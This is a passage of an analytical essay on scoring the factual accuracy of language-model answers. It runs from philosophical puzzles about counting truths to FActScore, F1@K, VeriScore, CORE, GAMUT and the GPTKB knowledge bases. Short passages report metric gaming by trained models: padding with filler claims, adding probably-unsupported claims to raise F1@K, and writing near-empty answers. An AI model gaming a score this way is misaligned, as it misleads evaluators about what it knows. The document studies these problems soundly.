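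| 95 true, 5 false | 95% | 3.1% | over 99.9% |

Each additional error roughly halves the share of conjunctions that are true, however many true claims the answer contains. The longest of the three answers therefore scores best when the units are claims and worst when they are conjunctions.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) reports that many philosophers see an enormous amount of double counting in any method that counts every logical consequence of a statement. Suppose it is hot and rainy, and a model says it is hot and not rainy. After a scorer has given credit for "it is hot" and deducted some for "it is not rainy", there is no reason to give more credit for "if it is not hot, it is not rainy", which is true only because its first part is false.

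Counting only basic claims avoids this but misses some content. "It is hot or rainy" implies neither "it is hot" nor "it is rainy", so an evaluator who looked only for basic claims would find nothing in it to count. A cautious model might well give answers of this form. The evaluator also has to know which claims are basic.

### Miller's weather example

Independence doesn't settle which claims are basic. David Miller showed this in the 1970s with an example about the weather. He was criticising Pavel Tichý's proposal to measure a theory's distance from the truth by its errors about basic facts, where a "theory" is any description, however short.

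Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. According to theory A, it is rainy and windy but not hot. According to theory B, it is not hot, not rainy and not windy. A has one error and B has three, so A looks much better.

Miller then introduces two new words:

- The weather is *Minnesotan* if it is hot if and only if it is rainy. In other words, it is either both hot and rainy or neither.
- The weather is *Arizonan* if it is hot if and only if it is windy.

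The actual weather is hot, rainy and windy. It is Minnesotan because it is both hot and rainy, and Arizonan because it is both hot and windy. In theory A, the weather is rainy and windy but not hot, so it is neither Minnesotan nor Arizonan. In theory B, the weather is not hot, rainy or windy. It is Minnesotan because it is neither hot nor rainy, and Arizonan because it is neither hot nor windy.

| | First vocabulary | Errors | Second vocabulary | Errors |
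|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | hot, rainy, windy | – | hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan | – |
| Theory A | not hot, rainy, windy | 1 | not hot, not Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 3 |
| Theory B | not hot, not rainy, not windy | 3 | not hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 1 |

A's factual precision falls from 67% to 0% and B's rises from 0% to 67%, though each theory still rules out exactly the same weather. The effect isn't always this large, since a theory on which it is windy but neither hot nor rainy has two errors in either vocabulary. But Raclavský observes in *Conceptual Dependence of Verisimilitude* that suitable definitions can give any false theory the maximum number of errors. He regards this as a reason to reject Miller's way of arguing.

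Either vocabulary can be defined in terms of the other. Someone who had grown up with the words "hot", "Minnesotan" and "Arizonan" could define "rainy" as "hot if and only if Minnesotan" and "windy" as "hot if and only if Arizonan". For that person, "rainy" would be the compound term and "Minnesotan" the simple one. Both vocabularies have three independent terms and distinguish the same eight kinds of weather, so there is no purely logical reason to count in one rather than the other.

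### Whether some vocabularies are privileged

One reply is that there are reasons outside logic to prefer some words over others. On this view, "hot", "rainy" and "windy" pick out real divisions in nature, while "Minnesotan" and "Arizonan" are artificial. The philosopher David Armstrong held that developed science has to discover which words pick out genuine properties.

Miller answers that the two vocabularies have equal standing. *Through a Glass Darkly*, by Miller and Taliga, illustrates this with the mathematics of ordering. A mathematician can take "less than" as the basic relation and require it to be asymmetric (if *x* is less than *y*, then *y* is not less than *x*) and transitive. Another can start from "less than or equal to" and adopt slightly different axioms. The two systems are interchangeable because each relation can be defined from the other, so it would be strange to insist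 that only one of them is basic.

This shows that equivalent systems can have different starting points, which a believer in natural joints can accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the further difficulty that people may not know where the joints are. Suppose someone learns only that it is rainy. If the right terms are "hot", "rainy" and "windy", theory A must have one error fewer than a theory that differs from it only in denying rain. If the right terms are "hot", "Minnesotan" and "Arizonan", A may have more errors than the other theory. There might be evidence about which properties are genuine, such as whether they enter into causal relations, but then the score depends on that evidence too.

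The same reversal can happen between two ordinary vocabularies, whereas in the weather example few evaluators would hesitate to choose rain and wind. Suppose that work on a bridge began in 1890 and ended in 1894. One model gives the dates as 1892 and 1894, and another gives 1892 and 1896. An evaluator who checks the start and end years finds one error in the first answer and two in the second. An evaluator who checks the start year and the length of the work, which is also an ordinary property, finds two errors in the first answer, because two years is wrong, and one in the second, because four years is right. Checking all three facts gives two errors each, though any two of them determine the third.

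Tichý's reply was more radical: he denied that the theories had been translated at all. For him, a possible world is a way of assigning truth values to a chosen set of basic attributes, and a proposition is a function from such worlds to truth or falsehood. If the basic attributes change, so do the worlds, and no sentence in one vocabulary expresses the same proposition as a sentence in the other. This is hard to accept as it stands, since "hot, rainy and windy" and "hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan" describe the same warm air and falling water.

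Raclavský defends a version of Tichý's position in terms of concepts. He compares Miller to someone who demands that a distance have the same number in metres and in yards. He argues that no system of concepts is absolute, so closeness to the truth has to be relative to one, and theories must be converted to the same basic concepts before anyone compares them. The comparison with yards seems to me to miss the problem Miller's example raises, which is that his conversion reverses which of two theories is closer to the truth. Converting metres to yards never changes which of two objects is farther away.

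Miller replied in *Not Much Has Changed. A Rejoinder to Raclavský* that Raclavský had not significantly advanced the discussion, while *Verisimilitude Vindicated* continued to judge closeness to the truth relative to a chosen set of basic concepts. An evaluator can follow Raclavský's advice by fixing a vocabulary and converting every answer to it. This ranks models consistently but gives no reason to prefer that ranking to the opposite one.

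### Whether more units mean more knowledge

Even if all these problems were solved, and everything a person knows divided into a definite, finite number of atomic truths, someone who knew more of those truths wouldn't necessarily have more knowledge. Treanor makes this point by comparing knowledge to sin, arguing that even if someone could count a person's sins, the amount of sin would matter on Judgement Day, not the number of sins.

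His main argument compares two people with extraordinary minds. Smith travels the world and eventually learns everything in the 30-volume *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, all of which the example assumes is true. He learns, for instance, that the universe contains many billions of galaxies. Jones has spent his whole life in a small, windowless room with nothing but a crude tape measure. He repeatedly pulls out the tape and remembers each result, such as a reading between 55 and 56 inches on the 32,535,113th pull.

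Nobody knows how many atomic truths an encyclopedia contains, so Treanor stipulates that Jones works fast enough to learn one tape-measure truth for every atomic truth that Smith learns. Each tape-measure truth must contain at least one atomic truth, so Jones knows at least as many atomic truths as Smith. Yet it seems clear that Smith knows far more and that Jones is still almost entirely ignorant. If so, the number of atomic truths a person knows doesn't determine how much they know.

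The problem remains even when the subject is limited. In another version, Smith learns everything in the encyclopedia about apples. Jones starts with just enough understanding to think about apples at all, then learns a vast number of truths such as that no apple has ever had its centre of gravity at this point, or at that one. These truths are all about apples, and their number can be increased without limit, but Jones has learned almost nothing about apples. An evaluator who restricts a test to one topic could therefore still count many truths that convey very little.

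A critic can object that Jones knows just as much as Smith but that what he knows is boring and useless, so these cases show a difference in value and not in amount. Treanor replies that this kind of value depends on who someone is and what they want, while the difference between Smith and Jones doesn't. He compares learning that the universe expanded enormously just after the Big Bang with learning that his shirt has an even number of threads. He thinks the fact about the universe would put someone in much greater contact with reality, even if the shirt mattered more to them.

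He also points out that someone who cares only about the quantity of truth can still prefer some truths to others. Gold miners prefer large veins to dust because the veins contain more gold, not because they want something other than gold. In the same way, people who look for significant truths and ignore trivial ones may just be looking for more truth.

The gold analogy shows that the critic's conclusion doesn't follow, but it doesn't prove that the difference is one of amount. Miners can weigh gold, but there is no agreed scale for truth. Treanor proposes measuring knowledge by how similar a person's picture of the world is to the world, though he acknowledges that similarity is poorly understood. Differences in amount are clearest when one claim implies another but not the reverse. "She was born in 1867" contains more information than "she was born in the nineteenth century", regardless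 of what anyone cares about. Smith's truths don't imply Jones's, so that comparison rests on intuition.

Counting equal units is a problem for an evaluator whichever side is right. If Treanor is right, the count is the wrong measure of how much a model knows. If the critic is right, the count may measure how much the model knows, but a model that knows many tape-measure readings could score as high as one that knows a lot of science.

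## Scores that count the claims in a model's answers

Evaluators who score long answers usually settle the question of units by convention. A language model splits the answer into atomic claims, and each piece it returns counts as one. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model answers a question about Marie Curie with "Marie Curie was a physicist who won two Nobel Prizes. She was born in Warsaw in 1870." The standard procedure then has four steps:

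1. A splitter, usually a language model, turns the answer into short claims that make sense on their own: Marie Curie was a physicist; Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes; Marie Curie was born in Warsaw; Marie Curie was born in 1870.
2. A search system retrieves passages that bear on each claim from Wikipedia or the web.
3. A judge, usually another language model, reads each claim next to its passages and labels it supported or unsupported. The first three claims pass. The fourth fails, because the passages give her birth year as 1867.
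4. The evaluator divides the supported claims by all the claims, which gives 3/4, or 75%.

The percentage still depends on how the answer is split into claims. If the splitter had added "Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize" to the list, four of the five claims would have been supported, or 80%.

### FActScore

FActScore, the 2023 method for scoring biographies, made this procedure standard. For an answer *y* that splits into a list of claims *A*, and a knowledge source *C*, the score of the answer is

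*f*(*y*) = (number of claims in *A* that *C* supports) / (number of claims in *A*)

and a model's FActScore is the average of *f*(*y*) over the prompts that it answers. Besides the assumptions already mentioned, that support is beyond dispute and that the source is consistent, Min and colleagues assume that every claim in an answer has the same weight. They chose biographies and Wikipedia because these fit the assumptions reasonably well.

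FActScore weights claims equally only within an answer. Because it averages over answers, a claim in a short answer counts for more than a claim in a long one. For example, a model might write one biography with 10 claims, all supported by the source, and another with 90 claims, 45 of them supported. Its FActScore would be 75%, the average of 100% and 50%, although only 55 of its 100 claims are supported.

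The original results are now history, but they show how the parts of the score interact. Human annotators corrected claim lists drafted by the model InstructGPT, and others checked the claims against Wikipedia, at a cost of about $4 per biography. They could label a claim supported, unsupported or irrelevant to the prompt. The published shares imply that irrelevant claims stayed in the denominator, so they counted against the model. The last column of this table recalculates the scores without them:

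| Model | Claims per biography | FActScore | Without irrelevant claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 26.3 | 42.5% | about 49% |
| ChatGPT | 34.7 | 58.3% | about 65% |
| PerplexityAI | 40.8 | 71.5% | about 85% |

PerplexityAI gains most from excluding irrelevant claims because it often copied search results that had little to do with the person. Excluding these claims widens its lead over ChatGPT from 13 points to about 21.

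ChatGPT's score fell from 80% to 16% as the people it described appeared less often in the text that models learn from. All three models were also less accurate later in a biography. Min and colleagues suggest that models mention the best-documented facts first and that early errors lead to later ones. If so, the claims in one answer should not be treated as independent evidence when calculating error bars.

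Because human checking is expensive, Min and colleagues built an automatic version. On ChatGPT's biographies, its best set-up came within 0.4 points of the human score, partly because its errors cancelled out. Using ChatGPT as the judge made the labels on individual claims more accurate, but it overestimated the score by 6.8 points because most of its mistakes were accepting claims that Wikipedia didn't support. On PerplexityAI's biographies, the first set-up's score was 9.9 points too low. A close match with human scores for one model is therefore weak evidence that the automatic score will be right for another.

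Among the 12 models scored with the automatic version of FActScore, GPT-4 and ChatGPT had similar precision, although GPT-4 made 61 claims per biography and ChatGPT made 37. Alpaca and Vicuna, two open models, also had similar precision at the same size, although Alpaca made about 17 claims and Vicuna about 51. FActScore leaves out this difference in the number of claims, which would matter to someone who wants an informative biography.

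### Adding recall with F1@K

SAFE, a method that Wei and colleagues published in 2024, checks claims against Google Search and combines precision with a simple form of recall. The evaluator chooses a number *K* of supported claims that a full answer should contain. If an answer makes *n* claims and the evidence supports *S* of them:

- precision is *P* = *S*/*n*
- recall is *R* = min(*S*/*K*, 1)
- F1@K = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), or 0 if *S* is 0

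The last line is the harmonic mean, an average that stays close to the lower of the two numbers. Take two invented answers, A with 20 supported claims out of 20 and B with 80 out of 100:

| | Precision | Recall, *K* = 64 | F1, *K* = 64 | Recall, *K* = 20 | F1, *K* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Answer B | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

B scores much higher than the other answer when *K* is 64 and lower when *K* is 20. They tie at *K* = 25, so the ranking depends only on whether a full answer should have more or fewer than 25 supported claims.

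F1@K also affects how much a model should guess. While *S* is below *K*, the score is 2*S*/(*n* + *K*). If the model adds a claim with probability *p* of being supported, the expected score becomes 2(*S* + *p*)/(*n* + 1 + *K*), which is an increase if *p* is greater than *S*/(*n* + *K*), or half the current score. For example, an answer with 20 supported claims out of 40 scores 0.4 at *K* = 60, so adding a claim with more than a 20% chance of being supported raises the expected score. Training a model on F1@K therefore rewards it for adding claims that are probably unsupported, until *S* reaches *K*.

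Including recall in a score prevents a model from scoring well by writing almost nothing. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained Llama-3.1-8B with five published methods for improving accuracy. One of them, FAITH, reduced the average biography to three words. It had the highest precision, 0.374 against 0.351 for the original model, but an F1 of about 0.04 against 0.37.

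### Where *K* comes from

Measuring recall normally requires a list of the facts that an answer should contain. The usual reason for using *K* instead, given in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025), is that nobody can write a complete list for an open-ended question. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) describes *K* as the number of supported facts beyond which a user no longer cares about recall. In that paper's task, the model must write a text containing a given set of claims, so *K* is the size of that set.

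For most tasks there is no such set, and evaluators derive *K* from the models' own answers. VeriScore (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024), a successor to SAFE, sets *K* to the median number of claims in all the tested models' answers to a type of prompt. *K* was 11 for ordinary chatbot requests and 32 for LongFact, a set of questions written to draw out long factual answers. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses VeriScore as its main measure but sets *K* to the median number of supported claims, which can't be higher than the median number of all claims.

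With either median, a model's score depends on which other models are in the test. Amatya and colleagues rescored the same biographies with the values of *K* that different groups of models would have produced. A group that included five versions of the terse FAITH model gave a *K* of 5, and one model scored alone gave 29. The original Llama's F1 was 0.442 at *K* = 5 and 0.331 at *K* = 29. The order of the six models didn't change, probably because all except FAITH wrote biographies of similar length. But the statistically significant lead that one method, FactGRPO, had over the original model at *K* = 20 disappeared at *K* = 23.

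The effect on rankings can be larger when models' answers differ in length. Song and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-3.5. The one that wrote about 9 sentences per answer averaged 43.5, and the one that wrote about 16 averaged 56.0. They attribute the first version's low score to lost recall, and consider it debatable whether longer answers should always be preferred.

Even with a sensible *K*, this kind of recall measures only how many supported claims an answer has, so any *K* supported claims earn full recall, even if they are trivial.

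### Choosing which claims to count

FActScore and SAFE try to split everything in a text into claims. Song and colleagues found that SAFE produced claims such as "3.2 is a number" and "I am 1000% better", which are trivial or impossible to check. SAFE also drew four overlapping claims from one description of Longwood House: that it is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best, and one of the best in the world.

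VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, each of which describes a single event or state with the details needed to identify it. It keeps "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California" as one claim, so a wrong year makes the whole claim unsupported. A method that split it into three claims would still give credit for the founder and the place. The extractor also reads the neighbouring sentences so that it can replace pronouns with names, and it ignores advice, opinions and fiction. It found 0.03 claims per sentence in GPT-4's short stories and 2.31 in GPT-4's continuations of non-fiction books.

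Three annotators compared VeriScore's claim lists with SAFE's and preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgements. The comparison somewhat favoured VeriScore, because Song and colleagues left out SAFE's relevance check to save time and money. They say this check also removes verifiable claims, but it might have removed some trivial claims too.

They then scored 16 models from 2023 and 2024 on six types of prompt. GPT-4o had the highest average, 66.5, but its scores ranged from 86.7 on LongFact to 51.5 on the chatbot requests. Mistral-7B, a much smaller model, scored highest on those requests, with 54.8. Biography scores alone would have been a poor guide to which model was most accurate in conversation.

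Restricting the count to verifiable claims doesn't remove claims that are easy to get right. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked a chatbot to write obviously true statements about the footballer Adil Rami and repeat them in different words. It wrote that he is a professional football player, part of a football squad and a player in a football league. Models trained to write like this can easily pass 80% precision without conveying substantial knowledge.

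CORE is a filter between the splitter and the judge. It first gives each claim a weight. The evaluator lists "bleached" claims that are true of nearly everyone in the relevant category, such as "this person exists" and "this person is famous". For each claim being weighted, a trained model estimates its probability *P* given each bleached claim, and the weight is the lowest value of −log *P*. With natural logarithms, a claim with a probability of 99% gets a weight of 0.01 and one with a probability of 0.1% gets 6.9. An optimiser then chooses the set of claims with the highest total weight in which no claim implies another and most are contained in the original text. The judge checks only the chosen claims.

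A claim and its paraphrase imply each other, so CORE can keep only one of them. The same rule applies to chains such as "Michael Collins was a pilot", "Michael Collins was the Command Module Pilot" and "Michael Collins was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11", from which CORE keeps only the last. Sometimes CORE keeps a combined claim instead of its parts. If a model's answer includes the claim that a coin lands both heads and tails, counting the two halves separately gives a score of 50%, while CORE keeps the combined claim and gives 0%.

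The rule against repetition needs only a decent test of whether one claim implies another, but the weights depend on what the evaluator treats as obvious. They also measure how surprising a claim is rather than how much anyone learns from it. Jones's tape-measure readings would pass the filter because no reading implies another, and they would get high weights because each exact reading is improbable in advance.

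Unfiltered scores still have this weakness in 2026. FactGRPO rewards a model mainly for the share of its claims that evidence supports. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, a model trained with an early version of FactGRPO said it had no information about him and then described what garden designers do. The answer earned 0.93 on a reward component whose maximum is just under 1. Amatya and colleagues call such claims filler, and found it in 178 to 223 of 490 biographies for each model that wrote at length. Removing claims that a language model labelled irrelevant lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on general questions. The real effect is probably smaller, because human annotators agreed with only 55% of the removals they checked.

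### When the splitter changes

Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, tested how much the splitter matters. They took biographies of 500 people written by each of 12 models, ran the same text through six splitters, and got different FActScores. Because a splitter can invent claims, they compared the splitters by counting only the claims supported by the sentence they came from. The average number of supported claims per biography ranged from 20.0 to 42.3 across the splitters, and was about 32 for FActScore's own.

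The splitter with 42.3 is based on Russell's logical atomism, in which an atomic fact is a property of one individual or a relation between individuals. Wanner and colleagues split 21 example sentences by hand to show a language model what to do. They don't require the claims to be independent, so the same information can count twice. They also treat the splitter that produces the most supported claims as the best. This is reasonable for locating errors, since small claims make it easy to see exactly which part of a sentence is wrong. It is a weaker reason to use the resulting percentage, because a splitter can keep producing more true claims from the same sentence without ever reaching claims that can't be split further.

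A splitter can also hide errors or create them. One of their examples is the sentence "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic." If the splitter returns only the claim that he was a mathematician, the sentence scores 100%. If it adds a claim that he was a dancer, the model's score falls because of something the model never wrote.

Smaller checks suggest that splitters make mistakes fairly rarely but often differ in how many claims they find. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), ChatGPT and human annotators got different numbers of claims from 66 of 277 sentences, and ChatGPT got more from 48 of those. *VetScore* (2026), a method for scoring answers to veterinary questions, split 11 of 120 passages incorrectly when its developers checked them by hand. Correcting those splits changed the affected scores by 0.07 on average, or 0.006 averaged over all 120 passages. These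 corrections fixed mistakes without changing what was meant to count as one claim, whereas Wanner and colleagues compared splitters that differ on what counts as one.

Splitting claims into parts can also change the verdicts. *MiniCheck* (2024) reports a test in which a claim passed only if all of its parts passed. Each claim still counted once, however many parts it had, so any change in the results came from the checking. GPT-4's accuracy as a judge hardly changed, specialised checkers got better in some cases and worse in others, and the cost rose two to four times. *CREDENCE* (2026) cites *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu et al., 2025) for the finding that very fine splitting can make fact-checking worse.

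Two other papers help explain these mixed results. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting a claim improves the verdicts only when each part comes with evidence chosen for that part, and can make the verdicts worse when the evidence for the whole claim is reused. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) found that how finely claims should be split depends on the judge, and that FActScore's splitter doesn't suit every judge. It therefore trains a small splitter to fit a given judge. This may well improve the verdicts, but the number of claims in an answer then depends partly on which judge is used.

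The splitter can also extract different claims from the same answer when it is run again. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same answers, the two lists of claims were identical for fewer than half of the answers.

### When the source changes

The source used to check claims can affect precision more than the choice of model. Amatya and colleagues checked biographies first against web search results and then against the person's Wikipedia article. With Wikipedia, precision fell by about 20 points for the models that wrote at length, and their ranking changed. Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that the web supported. Switching sources changed the biographies' precision far more than any of the five training methods did.

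VeriScore labels a claim unsupported if search results contradict it or are inconclusive. Most unsupported claims are inconclusive, so they are not known to be false. Song and colleagues had annotators compare 320 claims with search results, which supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 2.8% and were inconclusive for the other 42%. The researchers later examined their own pipeline, and one inconclusive claim was that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, which began in 1868. No search result mentioned both stuffed tigers and the period.

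Claims about how two facts are connected are especially hard to check. A model might write that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship solidified his reputation as a martial artist. A source can support the victory and the reputation without supporting "solidified", which is the main claim of the sentence. If the splitter separates the two facts, the claim that connects them is lost. If it keeps them together, a search will probably not show whether that claim is true.

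Amatya and colleagues had human annotators audit 300 claims. Among the claims on which both annotators agreed, 97% of VeriScore's acceptances were correct, but only 65% of its rejections were. Its precision figures are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

An evaluator has to decide how to treat an answer that contains no claims. FAITH often produced such answers to general questions. Its average precision was 10.1% when those answers were scored as zero and 78.1% when they were left out.

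A claim-based percentage measures the precision of one answer to one prompt, and it depends on the splitter and the source. A model's score is the average of these percentages. Such scores are most useful for comparing models whose answers went through the same process, as in Lage and Ostermann's test, where the ranking of ten models hardly changed between set-ups. When models score close together, however, even their ranking can depend on the source, as the Wikipedia check shows.

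### Measuring recall against expected facts

The alternative to *K* is to write down which facts an answer should contain. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) automates this with a system that retrieves documents for a question, extracts facts from them and merges the duplicates. A language model then rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance (how directly it helps to answer the question) and salience (how central it is to the topic). Each rating *r* is rescaled to (*r* − 1)/4, between 0 and 1, and the fact's importance is a weighted sum of the two rescaled ratings. If both weights are 1, a fact with a relevance of 5 and a salience of 3 has an importance of 1 + 0.5 = 1.5.

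The system can keep all the facts or only the most important ones. Plain recall is the share of the kept facts that the answer covers, and weighted recall is the total importance of the covered facts divided by the total importance of all the kept facts. If three facts have importances of 2, 1 and 0.5, an answer that covers only the first has a plain recall of 33% and a weighted recall of 57%. The two ratings probably overlap a lot, since the instructions to the rating model define salience as importance for answering the question.

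Jafari and colleagues tested Llama-3.1 in two sizes, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. With all facts counted equally, the ranges were:

| Prompts | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 183 biographies | 6.3–14.1% | 3.0–10.9% |
| 200 LongFact questions | 28.6–38.6% | 30.3–44.4% |
| 200 varied instructions (LongForm) | 20.1–33.4% | 4.4–8.5% |

They conclude that models are much better at precision than at recall. The results on the biographies and the varied instructions support this, but on LongFact three of the six models had higher recall than precision. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the highest recall and the lowest precision on LongFact, and made about eight claims for every reference fact. GPT-4o mini made about five claims per reference fact and had nearly the same recall as Gemini.

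GPT-4o mini's precision on biographies is only 13.3%, whereas ChatGPT scored 58.3% on the same 183 people in the original FActScore study in 2023. The newer model is unlikely to be so much worse. Human annotators in 2023 could consult all of English Wikipedia, but the automatic system used only the passages it retrieved, which yielded about 11 reference facts per person. GPT-4o mini made more than twice that many claims, so many true ones probably had no reference fact to support them. The recall figures depend on the same passages.

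Jafari and colleagues found that models cover the most important one or five facts on the list fairly well, but are less reliable on the full list.

A list of separate facts also describes many good answers poorly. If someone asks which dishes use a certain ingredient, a good answer names several, but no particular dish is necessary. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) introduces GAMUT, a benchmark designed for such cases. It has 1,813 questions about photographs, most of them taken with smart glasses, in ten everyday areas such as food, plants and vehicles. Each question has a rubric, or marking scheme. Its items can be single facts, lists in which every entry is required, lists from which some entries are enough, processes with ordered steps, or relationships between things. Each item is classed as answer-critical, valuable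 or context.

Fixed rules turn each rubric into simple checks, about 15 per question. An answer-critical list of seven acceptable dishes becomes one answer-critical check, "mention at least 2 of the following", and seven valuable checks, one for each dish. A process gets one check per step and another for the order. A language model then decides whether the answer meets each check, partly meets it, misses it or contradicts it. If the numbers of these verdicts within one level of importance are *M*, *P*, *S* and *C*, the score for that level is

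(*M* + 0.5*P* − 2*C*) / (*M* + *P* + *S* + 2*C*)

An answer that meets six checks, partly meets one, misses two and contradicts one scores 4.5/11, or 41%. If the model had left out the contradicted point, it would have scored 6.5/10, or 65%. The total score weights the answer-critical level at 0.6, the valuable level at 0.3 and the context level at 0.1.

Chen and colleagues tested 14 models. The table shows six of them, with scores for the original questions, the verdicts on those questions, and scores for a text-only version that names the object in the photograph:

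| Model | Score | Met | Missed | Contradicted | Text-only score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.7 | 55.2% | 29.2% | 4.1% | 73.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.1 | 45.3% | 38.6% | 2.6% | 59.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.8 | 52.1% | 30.5% | 5.9% | 66.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 42.6 | 39.5% | 42.0% | 4.5% | 58.5 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 33.0 | 39.4% | 39.8% | 8.7% | 47.2 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 5.1 | 14.2% | 68.3% | 8.3% | 17.7 |

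Omissions far outnumber contradictions for every model, but contradictions still affect the ranking. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL met almost the same share of checks, but GPT-5.4 scored nearly ten points higher, mainly because it contradicted the rubric about half as often. Claude Opus 4.8 came third of the 14 models on the original questions and fifth on the text-only version, which names the object, so part of its advantage came from the photographs.

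Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted the rubrics, judged the answers and ranked first. Chen and colleagues repeated the judging with Claude Opus 4.8 and got the same ranking, with every score within 1.8 points of the original. This is good evidence against bias in the judging, but it does not test for bias in the rubrics, which both judges used. Human annotators revised the drafts and checked their sources, but if the final rubrics still favored the kinds of facts Gemini tends to include, both judges would give higher scores to answers that include them.

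GAMUT's checks also cover only what is in the rubric. Naming an eighth dish doesn't change the score, and an invented detail lowers it only if it contradicts one of the checks. An evaluator who wants to catch other invented details still has to check the answer's claims one by one.

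## Attempts to list everything a model affirms

Researchers can have a model write out everything it affirms and then check the list, instead of starting from a rubric. If the list were complete, an evaluator could calculate the share of true claims among everything the model affirms, rather than only among its answers to chosen prompts.

### How GPTKB builds its list

Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced GPTKB, a list of 101 million statements from the small OpenAI model GPT-4o-mini, in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*. Each statement is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Nelson Mandela, award, Nobel Peace Prize). The procedure has five steps:

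1. Choose one entity as the seed. Hu and colleagues chose Vannevar Bush, the American engineer who anticipated hyperlinks in 1945.
2. Ask the model for all the facts it knows about that entity, as triples. The prompt asks for an empty list if the model doesn't know the subject.
3. Ask the model which of the objects are named entities, such as people, places or companies, and put the new ones in a queue. Dates and ordinary phrases go no further.
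4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each entity in the queue, working outwards from the seed in layers. The researchers stopped after ten layers.
5. Merge duplicates. Software folds each relation name into a more common one if their meanings are close enough, which cut 788,000 names to 567,000. It merges two people if they have the same birth date, similar names and 30% of their triples in common.

The run took 27 hours and cost about $3,500, and its output still contained many duplicates. The river Elbe appears under five names, with conflicting lengths of 1,094 km under three and 1,091 km under two, so a plain count includes five claims about the length of one river.

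Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise with a larger model in *GPTKB v1.5*. Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) published a third version, GPTKB 2.0, in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*. This version merges duplicates during the run and gives every entity a short description to distinguish, for example, the city of Munich from the film *Munich*.

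| Version | Model | Triples | Entities | Judged true by a language model | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTKB | GPT-4o-mini | 101 million | 2.9 million | 31% | $3,500 |
| GPTKB v1.5 | GPT-4.1 | 100 million | 6.1 million | 75% | $14,000 |
| GPTKB 2.0 | GPT-5.1 | 38.4 million | 1.6 million | 92.8% | $6,992 |

Multiplying triples by the share judged true gives about 31, 75 and 36 million. By the first naive measure, then, GPT-5.1 affirms fewer than half as many truths as the older GPT-4.1. The more likely explanation is that the runs went on for different lengths and removed different numbers of duplicates. If GPTKB 2.0 had treated every distinct name as a separate entity, it would have had 2.3 million entities instead of 1.6 million, and the eurozone would have had 365 members instead of 30. (The real number is 21.)

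### Checking the list

Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025) examined GPTKB v1.5 in *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (also titled *Mining the Mind*). For 100 triples from each layer, they searched the web for the subject and object together and gave the top five snippets to another model, Llama-3.1-70B, which labelled 75% of the triples true and another 5.5% plausible. They conclude that the model's knowledge is much less accurate than benchmarks suggest. OpenAI reports that GPT-4.1 scores 90.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects.

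The gap is real, but it is between scores on two very different sets of claims. In a sample of 1,000 entities from the list, 60% belonged to the humanities, 24% to the arts and 0.2% to science. A model can also earn marks on a multiple-choice test by guessing, whereas a triple counts as true only if the snippets support it.

The merging software probably caused some of the errors, too. Ghosh and colleagues collected 50 triples that they could not verify by hand. In 32, the object was wrong. For example, the list gives William McKinley as the current representative of an Ohio district. Another 9 had dubious relations, probably because the software had merged relations that mean different things, so GPT-4.1 may never have affirmed those 9.

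The treatment of "plausible" triples can matter even more. In the first GPTKB, the judge labelled 31% of the triples true, 61% plausible and 7% false. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy is therefore 31% or 92%, depending on whether plausible triples count as correct.

A human check of 200 triples from GPTKB 2.0 found 94.5% true (give or take about three points) and 2% false. Some of the improvement probably comes from the newer model and some from the descriptions, since only 83.5% of GPT-5.1's triples were true in a pilot test without descriptions. GPT-5-nano, the smallest model in that pilot, did slightly better, with 86.5%. But it listed a median of 8 triples per entity, compared with 47 for GPT-5.1, so GPT-5.1 produced several times as many true ones.

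A list can also consist of longer texts. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, had GPT-5-mini write about a million encyclopedia articles, following the links in each article to find new subjects. In a sample of 1,000 articles, 567 were on subjects that had a Wikipedia entry. For those, Wikipedia supported 68.4% of the claims, contradicted 1.2%, and neither supported nor contradicted 30.5%. The supported share fell from 84.6% two links from the starting subject to 56.0% six links away, while the contradicted share stayed around 1%.

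Saeed and Razniewski take this to mean that the model does not assert more falsehoods about obscure subjects, and that there is just less evidence to check its claims against. The figures don't establish this, because a source that contains little about a subject can't contradict many false claims about it. The undecided claims could therefore include more inventions as subjects become more obscure.

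### Whether the listing ends and gives the same result twice

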